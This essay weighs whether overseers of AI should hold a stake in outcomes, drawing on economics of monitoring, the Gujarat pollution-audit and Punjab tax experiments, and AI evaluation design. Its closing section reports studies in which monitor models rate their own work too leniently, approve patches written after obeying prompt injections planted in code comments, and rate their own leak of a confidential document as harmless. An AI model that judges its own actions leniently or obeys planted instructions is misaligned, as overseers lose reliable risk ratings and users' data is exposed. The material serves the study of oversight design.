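# Should those who oversee AI have a stake in the outcome? Separating control rights from payoff rights

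## What control rights and payoff rights are, and why they might be held apart

An overseer of artificial intelligence is any person, body or model whose job is to check what an AI system or its developer has done or is about to do. Some developers run a monitor model, an AI model that reads another model's actions and rates them for risk. Outside evaluators test systems before release, and government agencies inspect companies and sometimes overrule them. A company's owners also act as overseers when they appoint the directors who can dismiss its managers.

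Someone who oversees AI can hold two kinds of rights. Control rights are powers to approve, block or publish something, or to appoint or dismiss someone. Payoff rights are claims on the gains or losses from a decision, such as shares, a fee that depends on the result or, if the overseer is an AI model, the reward that shapes it in training. Company law usually keeps the two together, on the theory that people decide more carefully when they bear the consequences. Courts separate them, so a judge who owns shares in the defendant has to step aside. It is not obvious which approach an overseer of AI should follow. Most of the arguments on either side come from economists and lawyers writing about firms, charities and police forces, long before anyone had to decide whether to release an AI model.

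### One share, two rights

An ordinary company share carries a vote and a claim on dividends. Someone who owns 1% of the shares casts 1% of the votes and receives 1% of whatever the company pays its shareholders. Staff, suppliers and lenders have fixed claims that are paid first, and shareholders keep what remains, which may be nothing. Economists call anyone in this position a residual claimant.

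A share's voting rights can be separated from its claim on profits. Some companies issue non-voting shares, whose owners collect dividends but have no vote. Others give the votes to a foundation or trust that cannot take the profits. An investor can also split ordinary shares privately. Suppose she buys 1,000 shares, then signs a contract under which a bank takes on any gain or loss from changes in their price. She still has 1,000 votes but no longer has a financial reason to care how the company does.

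"Stake" is the wider term, meaning anything an overseer gains or loses depending on how the overseen party fares, whether or not a contract mentions it. An overseer can also have an opposed stake, which means they gain when somebody finds or avoids harm. For example, an insurer loses money when harm occurs, and a bounty hunter earns money by finding it. An overseer with control rights but no payoff rights is disinterested in the old sense of the word, and may still care a great deal about the decision, as a good judge does.

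### Why give the overseer a stake

The classic argument for joining the two rights comes from Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's 1972 article "Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization". They imagined two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Anyone can see how much the pair has loaded, but not how much each man lifted, so each has a reason to slack: he gets all the benefit of resting but bears only part of the loss. A monitor can prevent this by watching them, but the monitor can slack too. Alchian and Demsetz argued that nobody needs to watch the monitor if the monitor is the residual claimant, who keeps what is left after the loaders receive their agreed wages. Any slacking the monitor prevents then adds to the monitor's own income. The monitor also needs the power to hire and dismiss team members and change each member's terms. The same person therefore holds both rights,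 and the payoff gives that person a reason to use the control well.

The argument holds only if the residual includes everything that matters, which is easy to miss in the cargo example. If the two men were tipping waste into a river, a monitor who kept the profits would push them to tip it faster, because the damage to the river would not reduce those profits.

Coupling control rights with payoff rights has worked well in companies, where the owners' money is most of what is at stake. Hu and Black (2006) wrote in *The New Vote Buying* that theory and evidence generally support it, and gave three reasons. Shareholders with money at risk have a reason to vote well. An outsider who thinks the managers are poor can buy enough shares to replace them. And managers' authority rests on directors chosen by the people who bear the losses. Hu and Black were worried about "empty voting", which means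 holding more votes than economic ownership, and which hedge funds had found inventive ways to do. Suppose a fund owns 1,000 shares and bets against 1,500. It has 1,000 votes and gains $500 each time the price falls by a dollar, so it profits by voting for whatever damages the company.

Scott (2007) reported for the radio programme Marketplace that Hu had found more than 20 cases of this in five years, but the law professor Jill Fisch doubted that the practice was widespread, because it works only where a vote binds the managers, as in mergers and board elections. That limit is less reassuring for AI oversight, because an overseer's control rights are of little use unless they are binding.

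The phrase covers two separate worries, though. The fund that bet against the company has a negative interest in it, so it may vote dishonestly. The investor who passed her risk to the bank has no interest at all, so she has no motive to harm the company or to read the papers before the meeting. A disinterested overseer is like the investor, and the worry is that such an overseer may make too little effort.

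### Why take the stake away

Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, gave the best-known argument on the other side in his 1980 article "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise". A nonprofit may make a profit but may not distribute it to the people who control it. Hansmann argued that people choose to deal with such firms because of "contract failure", which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) traces to an information gap between buyer and seller. A donor who pays for food to be sent overseas never sees it served, and a family choosing a nursing home cannot easily judge the care. An owner entitled to the savings would have both the motive and the opportunity to skimp, and the ban on distribution removes much of the motive. The public is in a similar position with safety tests of AI systems, because it pays for results it cannot inspect.

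Hwang and Lund (2025) point out limits to Hansmann's theory. They study nonprofits funded mainly by sales instead of donations, and find them in far more industries than contract failure would predict. The blog post's list includes Carlsberg and IKEA, and most people can judge beer and furniture for themselves. So the theory does not explain every firm without profit-taking owners, though its mechanism still makes sense where quality is hard to see. These firms also survive despite the inefficiencies that Hwang and Lund associate with the lack of shareholder control. Their survival counts against the strongest reading of Alchian and Demsetz, on which a monitor with no claim on the residual would neglect the job entirely.

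Another argument for separation comes from Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), which divides a decision into four steps: proposing a course of action, ratifying it, carrying it out, and monitoring the result. They called proposing and carrying out "decision management", and ratifying and monitoring "decision control". They hypothesised that where managers do not bear most of the financial effects of their decisions, the organisations that survive separate management from control. Auditors apply the same rule on a small scale when they advise that a clerk who sends out bills should not also record the payments. At the top of the organisation, decision control belongs to a board, which can hire, pay and dismiss the managers.

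Fama and Jensen separate the proposer from the ratifier, but they do not require the ratifier to be disinterested. Their argument is therefore not a case for overseers without a stake, though people sometimes take it as one. Where a few people own the whole residual, Fama and Jensen expect those owners to do the ratifying themselves. In their account, even the outside directors of large companies have something to lose. The direct pay is small, but most of them are managers elsewhere, and a visible failure of control lowers their value in the market for managers.

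Fama and Jensen also point out a drawback of stakes that is unrelated to honesty. If only people who carry the financial risk may decide, an organisation must choose its decision-makers partly for their wealth and willingness to bear risk, rather than for skill alone. But insiders tend to hold the knowledge that is hard to pass on, which is why Fama and Jensen expect managers to be the most influential members of a corporate board. An overseer from outside starts with less of that knowledge.

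### Paying enforcers

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered this problem for police and inspectors. According to Garoupa and Klerman's *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, their main worry was bribery. A public enforcer gains nothing from a conviction, while the offender would pay a good deal to avoid one. Becker and Stigler proposed letting private enforcers investigate, prosecute and keep the whole fine. An offender facing a $10,000 fine then can't offer an attractive bribe, because the enforcer already stands to collect $10,000.

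The replies showed how hard it is to set such a reward. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, argued that letting private enforcers keep the fine leads to too much enforcement. Suppose an offence does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in ten. A fine of $10,000 then makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. The high fine is meant to save money on detection, but a private enforcer who keeps it will spend more on detection to collect it. In Garoupa and Klerman's model, offender and enforcer both gain from a bribe if the reward is below the fine, and enforcers can profit by paying people to commit crimes if it is above. They found both kinds of corruption in England between 1200 and 1900, in the circumstances where the model predicted each. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, add that rewards for reporting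 violations reduce bribery but encourage enforcers to frame the innocent. An opposed stake therefore guards against leniency but creates a motive to find harm that is not there.

Becker and Stigler had another remedy, which involves no stake in the outcome: pay the enforcer more than any other job would, and dismiss anyone caught taking a bribe. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of teaching slides from MIT, gives the condition. Let *w* be the wage, *v* what the official could earn elsewhere, *b* the bribe and *p* the chance of detection. The official stays honest if

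*w* − *v* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*

To deter an official from taking a $100,000 bribe when the chance of detection is 20%, the job must be worth $400,000 more than the alternative. At a 50% chance, the required premium falls to $100,000, and when detection is nearly certain, it is close to zero. The extra pay is the same whether the official approves or blocks, so it gives the official no stake in the decision.

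The public hospitals of Buenos Aires fit this pattern in 1996 and 1997. In *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) tracked the prices that the hospitals paid for basic supplies after the city began auditing them. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose again to about 10% below their original level. Higher wages for purchasing officials made no difference in the first phase, when the officials could expect the most intense auditing, but were associated with lower prices later, when auditing was moderate. Good pay seems to encourage honesty when there is some chance of getting caught, and to matter less when that chance is very high.

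Separating control from payoff can weaken an inspector's reason to look for violations. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) modelled an inspector who monitors a factory for pollution and might take bribes from it. The prospect of a bribe gives the inspector a reason to look, so in their model a harsher penalty for corruption can increase pollution. They still conclude that society should stamp out bribery and find a better way to reward the work.

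### A release decision, worked through

Suppose that an AI company wants to release a model. The release would earn the company $1bn but carry a 10% chance of causing $20bn of harm to outsiders, for which the company would not have to pay. The expected harm is $2bn, twice the gain, so a good overseer would block the release. If the chance of harm were 4%, the expected harm would be $800m and a good overseer would allow the release. The expected harm equals the gain when the chance of harm is 5%. Suppose also that the chance is equally likely to be 4% or 10%, and that an overseer can find out which by doing $50,000 worth of work.

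An overseer who receives 0.1% of the profit gets $1m from release and nothing from a block. This overseer approves release at a 10% risk, which is wrong, and at a 4% risk, which is right only by luck. The stake also gives the overseer no reason to investigate, because no finding about outsiders' losses could change what the overseer wants to do. Making the company liable for those losses would help if it had enough money to pay them. At a 10% risk, release still has a positive expected profit for any company that can lose less than $10bn in total.

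The overseer with no stake gains nothing from approving a release or from spending $50,000 of effort to learn its true risk. Left to self-interest, this overseer skips the work and approves or blocks out of habit. Always approving is wrong when the risk is 10%, and always blocking is wrong when it is 4%. Compared with blocking everything, knowing the true risk is worth $100m on average, because half the time it permits a release with a net benefit of $200m. A claim on 0.05% of that net benefit would cover the cost of the work. But no company's accounts record the net benefit, which is profit minus the harm to everybody else.

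An insurer that must pay for the harm and receives nothing in return will refuse at both levels of risk, which is the wrong decision at 4%. A premium corrects this. At 4% the insurer breaks even at $800m and the company will pay up to $1bn, so they can agree on a price. At 10% the insurer needs $2bn, which the company will not pay. A $900m premium also gives the insurer good reason to do the $50,000 of work to find out which level of risk it faces, since it would expect to gain $100m at 4% and lose $1.1bn at 10%.

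| Overseer | 10% risk (should block) | 4% risk (should release) | Does the $50,000 of work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has 0.1% of the profit | Approves, wrongly | Approves, rightly | No |
| Has no stake | Right only if the habit is to block | Right only if the habit is to approve | Not from self-interest |
| Insurer, no premium | Blocks, rightly | Blocks, wrongly | No |
| Insurer, offered $900m | Blocks, rightly | Approves, rightly | Yes |

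The insurer comes out best partly because the example's assumptions favour it. If its overheads and risk aversion add more than 25% to the expected loss, the good release does not go ahead. If it can lose only $5bn before going bankrupt, its own expected loss from a release with a 10% risk is about $500m, so it will sell cover for a release that it ought to refuse.

### Honesty, effort and competence

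The three overseers fail in different ways, so it makes sense to ask three questions about any oversight arrangement. Is the overseer honest, meaning that it reports and decides according to what it finds? Does it make the effort to find anything? Is it competent to understand what it is looking at?

Removing payoff rights mostly helps with honesty, but overseers can still be bribed, and the sums in AI make it hard to prevent this with Becker and Stigler's high wage. A company that gains $1bn from a favourable decision could in principle offer nearly that much for it. Even with a 99% chance of detection, the job would have to be worth about $10m more than the overseer's next best option to deter them from accepting. Such a cash payment is improbable, but a well-paid post at the company two years later is much easier to imagine and harder to detect.

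Theories of incentives are weakest on competence, because they tend to assume that effort produces the truth. Suppose the overseer in the example is honest and hard-working, but uses a test that mistakes one level of risk for the other 20% of the time. Acting on its results loses an average of $20m per release compared with blocking everything. The test has to be right more than five times in six to be worth following. A stake may give an overseer a reason to look for a better test, but it does not provide one. The people most able to build a better test have often worked for the developers, and may still own shares in them.

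Money is only one thing an overseer can gain or lose. In *For-Profit Public Enforcement*, Lemos and Minzner (2014) asked why government lawyers on fixed salaries pursue record penalties of which they receive no part. Reputation is a large part of their answer, since a dollar figure is an easy measure of success. Career concerns can also push towards caution. An official who expects blame for a disaster, but none for a useful product that never appeared, will block the release at 4%. An evaluator who needs the developer's goodwill to run the next test could lose access by writing a harsh report. Friendship with the staff under review creates a similar stake, which rules about shareholdings don't address.

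Belief in a mission is the hardest of these to classify. Valentinov (2006), in *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint*, argued that removing the profit motive lets people serve a purpose directly. That may be the best answer to the problem of effort, because a believer will do the $50,000 of work without a financial stake. But belief may also bias an overseer's judgment, whether toward approving a release out of faith in the company's mission or toward finding danger in every test out of conviction that the technology is a menace.

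## Who picks and pays the inspector: field experiments in Gujarat and Punjab

Companies that need an outside audit usually choose and pay the auditor. This client-pays arrangement gives the auditor a stake in the verdict, because a client who dislikes it can hire someone else next year. The harm is hard to measure, since nobody normally knows what an honest audit would have found. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which four economists and the state's pollution regulator changed who picked and paid the auditors of several hundred factories, then had other people measure the same chimneys and drains to check the audits.

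### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The audits began after farmers sued the state government in 1995 for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court then ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, also inspected plants itself, but it was responsible for about 20,000 of them and had too few staff to inspect them all.

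An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, sampled its air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the Board. As safeguards, the rules required each audit team to have members with suitable degrees, audit at most 15 plants a year and renew its certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The Board could strike off anyone who filed a false report, but the plant still hired and paid the auditor.

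Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and both plants and auditors said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the samples. Competition had driven the price down, as it does in most markets, but the plants buying the audits wanted a cheap report that showed compliance, while the Board and the plants' neighbours needed accurate figures.

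Everyone involved knew that the system worked badly. The Board thought the reports too unreliable to use as evidence, so it hardly reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the Board was not following up on them, and lost.

### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, while the rest stayed under the existing one.

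In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor from the certified audit firms that had volunteered. They paid the auditors from a central pool of money they had raised for the study. The fee was a flat, non-negotiable 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work with a small margin.

Staff from engineering colleges then re-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. The auditors knew their readings might be re-checked. The colleges did not compete with them for work, because they audited only a different class of plant.

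In the first year auditors faced no stated penalty for inaccuracy. In the second year the researchers added pay for accuracy. For each pollutant they took the difference between the auditor's reading and the re-check, and divided it by the standard deviation of the re-checks to compare pollutants measured in different units. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures into one score per auditor. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. An overstatement of one pollutant could offset an understatement of another in the score, but the scheme rightly rewarded accuracy regardless of whether an auditor reported high or low pollution.

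The auditors had a payoff that depended on their work but no stake in how the plant fared. This is one way to give a disinterested overseer a reason to make an effort.

### What the auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to re-check plants in the old system, without warning the auditors there. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported most plants as just inside the limit, where a reading is unlikely to attract the Board's attention.

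| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Some of the false readings made plants look dirtier than they were. The re-checks found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported, and the owners of those plants had nothing to hide. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. So auditors under the old system put in too little effort as well as being too dishonest, and it would have been hard to tell from a report alone which was the problem.

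Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the table shows.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. This let Duflo and colleagues compare each firm with itself, which matters because the new system might have attracted better auditors. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. A narrower comparison of these firms' readings with the re-checks pointed the same way but was too imprecise to be conclusive. It seems that firms that had been filing false reports knew how to measure pollution, and did so when the arrangement rewarded it.

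### What the plants did

About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that pollution from plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than from plants in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. If the top 1% of readings are capped, the estimated reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations.

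The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The reductions seem to have come from the dirtiest plants, and the Board's record of penalties probably explains why. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, the Board threatened closure or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, so a moderate polluter had little to fear from an honest report. When a plant exceeded ten times the limit, the Board took these steps in more than 70% of cases. The auditors could supply the facts, but the Board's control rights gave plants a reason to act on them.

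The same researchers ran a parallel experiment in which the Board inspected some plants more often. According to a project summary on Grantome, a research grant website, this improved compliance only modestly and cost a lot, because the Board had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. The audit reform looked like better value: Duflo and colleagues tentatively put its cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though they warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

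### Which change made the difference

Nobody knows how much of the improvement in Gujarat came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that central payment by itself makes auditors honest.

The parts probably depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when their fees come from a pool. If nobody re-checks the readings, an auditor can collect a generous fee without visiting the plant, and perhaps take a bribe as well. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee were too low to cover the cost of the measurements.

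The evidence on pay for accuracy is a little better, because the bonuses started a year after the other changes. During that first year, reported pollution at plants in the new system fell gradually, presumably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonuses started, it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to plants in the old system. This suggests the bonuses made reports more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time.

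Surprise re-checks also seem to improve accuracy. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at such plants afterwards, even though those plants still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative.

Higher pay, Becker and Stigler's remedy, may have done less than it appears. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per plant under the new system than under the old one, but measuring properly cost them about 26,000 more, so on average an auditor who had been inventing readings would not have gained by switching to honest work in the new system. A large salary premium was therefore probably not what persuaded these auditors to start measuring.

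### What survived of the reform

The Board's leaders approved a permanent version in 2012. They needed the High Court's agreement because the court had created the audits, and the new rules took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the Board's officials can choose them. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), a notice on a legal compliance site, shows that the Board still planned to allot auditors at random for 2020–21.

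What happened to central payment is less clear. The grant summary on Grantome mentions "central payment of all third-party pollution audits", while J-PAL writes that industries pay a fixed cost for their audits. These descriptions could both be true if the plants pay into a common account, but they would also fit a system in which each plant pays its own auditor a set price. Even that system would prevent the bargaining that had driven fees below the cost of the work.

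The on-site re-checks did not continue. 3ie reported that, as of 2019, the Board's officials were reading through the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the Board had adopted the suggestions "which were practicable" and kept the rest for later. Officials gave no specific reason, but 3ie thought that money, staffing and the influence of existing auditors might all have contributed. Without re-checks, auditors could not be paid for accuracy as they were in the experiment, and no one could tell whether the 80% fall in false readings had lasted.

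*Other important issues*, a 2022 chapter by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, reviewed 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. It found mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from the Board's inspections and automatic monitors. Only six reports estimated a plant's total air emissions, and five of those did so incorrectly. These findings don't prove dishonesty, and many of the plants were power stations, refineries and other large works, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized factories. But the Board had not challenged the auditors about the missing figures. The state had cut the Board from 728 posts to 505 in 2018, while its workload was growing.

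Other states studied the reform without adopting it. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules call for random assignment and bar auditors from family or financial ties to the plants they audit. However, another clause allows auditors to take on audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit, and the method of payment is left to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) pointed out that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest arising from payment, the problem that prompted the Gujarat experiment.

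The national scheme has been slow to start. According to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, in March 2026 the ministry chose the council to run it. In June, would-be auditors still could not get an application form.

### Paying tax inspectors a share

The government of Punjab, Pakistan, tried the opposite approach and gave its property tax inspectors a large stake in what they found. *Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2016) evaluated the scheme over two years.

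The tax department divides the province's cities into 482 areas. A team of three officials in each area decides what every property owes. The researchers picked 218 areas at random, and the government paid the teams there an average of 30% of whatever they collected above a benchmark based on past revenue. Many officials were able to at least double their salaries.

After two years, revenue in these areas was about 10% higher than elsewhere and had grown 46% faster. The simplest version, which rewarded revenue alone, raised collections of the current year's tax the most, by about 16%. A second version, which also adjusted the bonus for taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments, raised collections by only about 8% and slightly improved satisfaction. A third version let the department judge performance on broader criteria and had no clear effect on revenue.

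Bribes also went up. Suppose a homeowner owes 10,000 rupees but bribes an inspector to send a bill for 4,000. An inspector on a fixed salary wants a bribe large enough to cover the risk of getting caught. An inspector who receives 30% of the revenue also gives up 1,800 rupees by hiding the other 6,000, so the lowest acceptable bribe rises by 1,800. If the homeowner can still afford the bribe, the state collects nothing extra. Otherwise, the homeowner pays the full tax.

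Performance pay for tax inspectors in Punjab raised both revenue and bribes. Khan and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 taxpayers. Most of those in areas with performance pay reported no change in their tax, but they estimated the usual bribe at about 32% (roughly $6) more than taxpayers elsewhere did, and said bribes were more frequent. The extra revenue came from a small number of properties that inspectors had newly assessed or reassessed. These properties were worth more than average, and their owners reported paying much more tax but did not report the increase in bribes.

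As Garoupa and Klerman's model would predict, a reward of only 30% left plenty of room for a deal. The opposite danger, that inspectors would invent liabilities to increase their pay, did not show up in the overall figures, and reassessed properties seem to have been taxed at about the right level on average. That may be partly because the tax follows a formula based on a property's size, location and use, all of which an outsider can check.

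Giving inspectors a stake made them work harder and earned the government a good return, but it did not make assessments much more accurate across the whole tax roll. The inspectors concentrated on valuable properties, where an hour's work could earn them the most, while most owners kept their old arrangement with the inspectors but paid more for it.

### Bias without lying

An auditor who writes down a reading without taking one knows that it is false. Many judgments are less clear-cut, and a stake in the outcome can mislead people who are trying to make them honestly. Duflo and colleagues mention earlier work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors cannot remain impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

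Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman tested this in "Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias" (2010). They gave volunteers information about a company for sale and asked them to estimate its value. Some volunteers played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The sellers' auditors publicly gave higher valuations than the buyers' auditors. The researchers then asked for private estimates and paid the volunteers according to how close these came to the judgment of impartial experts.

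The gap remained even though exaggerating now cost money, which should have stopped anyone who was doing it to please a client. "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits", a 2002 *Harvard Business Review* article by Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore, reported a gap of about 30% in an experiment of this kind. The volunteers seemed to believe their own biased figures.

The 2002 article also described a study in which 139 professional auditors read about ambiguous accounting decisions. Those asked to imagine that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. None of them had a real client or fee to protect, so the bias could be worse in practice. But auditors on a real job also have more time, have colleagues who review their work, and could lose their licence, all of which could reduce the bias.

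If the bias is unconscious, punishing dishonesty will not remove it, because the auditors do not think they are being dishonest. The Gujarat results don't contradict this. A pollution reading leaves little room for interpretation, so most of the problem there was probably deliberate invention or neglect, which people can stop when they have a reason to. The laboratory results are more relevant to an overseer who has to judge mixed evidence.

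A common remedy is to disclose a conflict of interest rather than remove it. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins seen only briefly and from a distance, after receiving a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it more closely. Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more for high guesses suggested about $20 when the conflict was not disclosed and about $24 when it was.

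The guessers discounted this advice, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say, or because they feel that a warning has made exaggeration fair.

Later experiments did not always find this harm. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found none in "Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps" (2013). Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found a benefit in "Nothing to Declare" (2014), where many advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Disclosure therefore seems most useful when an overseer can give up the stake. It is a poor remedy for an evaluator whose only income comes from the companies it evaluates.

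### What applies to AI evaluation

An AI developer that hires its own outside evaluator is in a similar position to a Gujarat plant before the reform. It can choose a firm known for lenient reports, offer a fee that covers only a quick review, and hire a different firm next time. The experiment gives some support to proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund, but it gives more support to a package in which someone other than the developer also chooses the evaluator and checks the work.

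Random assignment will be harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do roughly the same job at hundreds of plants. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and few outside teams can test them well. If there are only three qualified evaluators, a developer can try to stay on good terms with all of them. Duflo and colleagues also note that assignments of more than a year may work better where auditors need time to learn a client's business, which is surely true of an AI company. But longer assignments also give evaluators more time to get too close to the company, a tradeoff that bank examiners face too.

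Re-checks would work for some AI tests. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 30% of a set of hacking problems, a second team can give the same version of the model the same problems and tools. With equal access and enough runs to allow for chance, the second team can find out whether the first reported its results accurately. Because there are so few major releases each year, it could repeat part of every evaluation instead of relying on a 20% sample.

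The Gujarat experiment did not address the problem of advance notice. Plants knew their audit dates beforehand under both systems and could have run their pollution controls harder on those days. A developer that knows which tests are coming can likewise prepare a model to do well on them. The re-checkers would have to watch for this, because two honest teams using the same tests would both report the flattering result.

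Rewards for specific flaws are also feasible, since someone else can usually confirm a flaw by reproducing it. Judging by the Punjab experiment, such rewards would encourage people to search harder, mostly for the flaws that earn the biggest payments. They would also increase the amount a company would have to pay to keep a finder quiet, though a company with a billion-dollar product to protect might still be able to afford it.

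An overall judgment of risk is much harder to check. Suppose one evaluator thinks a release has a 4% chance of causing a disaster, and another thinks 10%. If nothing goes wrong, they learn very little, because both thought that was the likely outcome. It would take 47 harmless releases of the same kind before the record favoured the lower estimate by twenty to one, and by then the models would have changed too much for the releases to be comparable. If there is a disaster, the evidence comes too late to help with that release.

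This makes it difficult to pay for accuracy as the researchers did in Gujarat, because there is no re-check reading to compare with the evaluator's estimate. A regulator could pay evaluators for agreeing with one another, but that would reward them for guessing the consensus, and they might all be wrong for the same reason. The regulator could still check whether evaluators ran the tests they described, left out awkward results or changed their conclusions after talking to the developer. Those checks would catch fabrication and neglect, but they would be less likely to catch an evaluator who ran every test properly, reported every result, and sincerely gave a valued client the benefit of the doubt.

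## Monitor models and the models they watch

A monitor model can be biased even though it collects no fee and owns no shares. AI models often rate their own work, or work that resembles it, more favorably than it deserves, much as people do when they have a side in a valuation. Developers can remove some of this leniency by changing how they show the work to the monitor, but the rest is harder to remove because it comes from what the two models have in common.

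### How a monitor works, and what it can have at stake

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, the policy model, to fix bugs in its software. The agent reads the code, writes a patch (a set of changes) and submits it to be added to the product. The company's system first sends the patch to a monitor model, with an instruction to rate the security risk from 0 to 10. If the rating is above a cut-off, say 6, the system blocks the patch or sends it to a person for review. The company chooses the cut-off by testing the monitor on patches of known quality.

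A monitor model can have something like a stake in its rating in three ways. It may be rating an action it took itself earlier in the same conversation. It may share its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with the policy model, or come from the same family of models. Or developers may train it on a score that rises when the policy model succeeds.

Only reward is a payoff right in the sense used for people. Authorship and kinship give the monitor no payoff, but they can bias its ratings in the same direction a payoff would. Each can occur without the others. For example, a fresh copy of the policy model that sees only the patch has kinship without authorship, and two unrelated models trained on a shared score have reward without kinship.

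### Authorship: rating its own action

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research programme MATS and the AI company Anthropic, measured the effect of authorship by changing where an action appeared in the conversation. A chat model reads a conversation as alternating user and model turns. In the baseline, the user presents the action in a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the "previous turn" format, the action appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks about it. In the "same turn" format, the model produces the action and rates it in one reply.

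The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2024 or 2025. In one task, the models tried to fix real bugs from public software projects, and the projects' own tests showed whether each patch worked. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that plausible but broken patches would be common.

They summarised the ratings with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. It therefore put about 11 pairs in a hundred in the wrong order when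 rating in the same turn, compared with about one in a new conversation.

GPT-5's ratings of its broken patches rose more than its ratings of working ones, and moving the cut-off can't fully correct for that. If all the ratings had risen equally, the company could easily have corrected for it by moving the cut-off.

Another task used prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. The researchers added comments to code files, posing as maintainers and asking for insecure code, and kept the cases where the policy model obeyed. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. The email tests produced more extreme reversals. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had itself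 leaked the document. Reversals in which a model judged its own action more harshly also occurred, but were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model who wrote the patch made little difference. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. Labels may matter more in other tasks, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they shift ratings in both directions. Khullar and colleagues also varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

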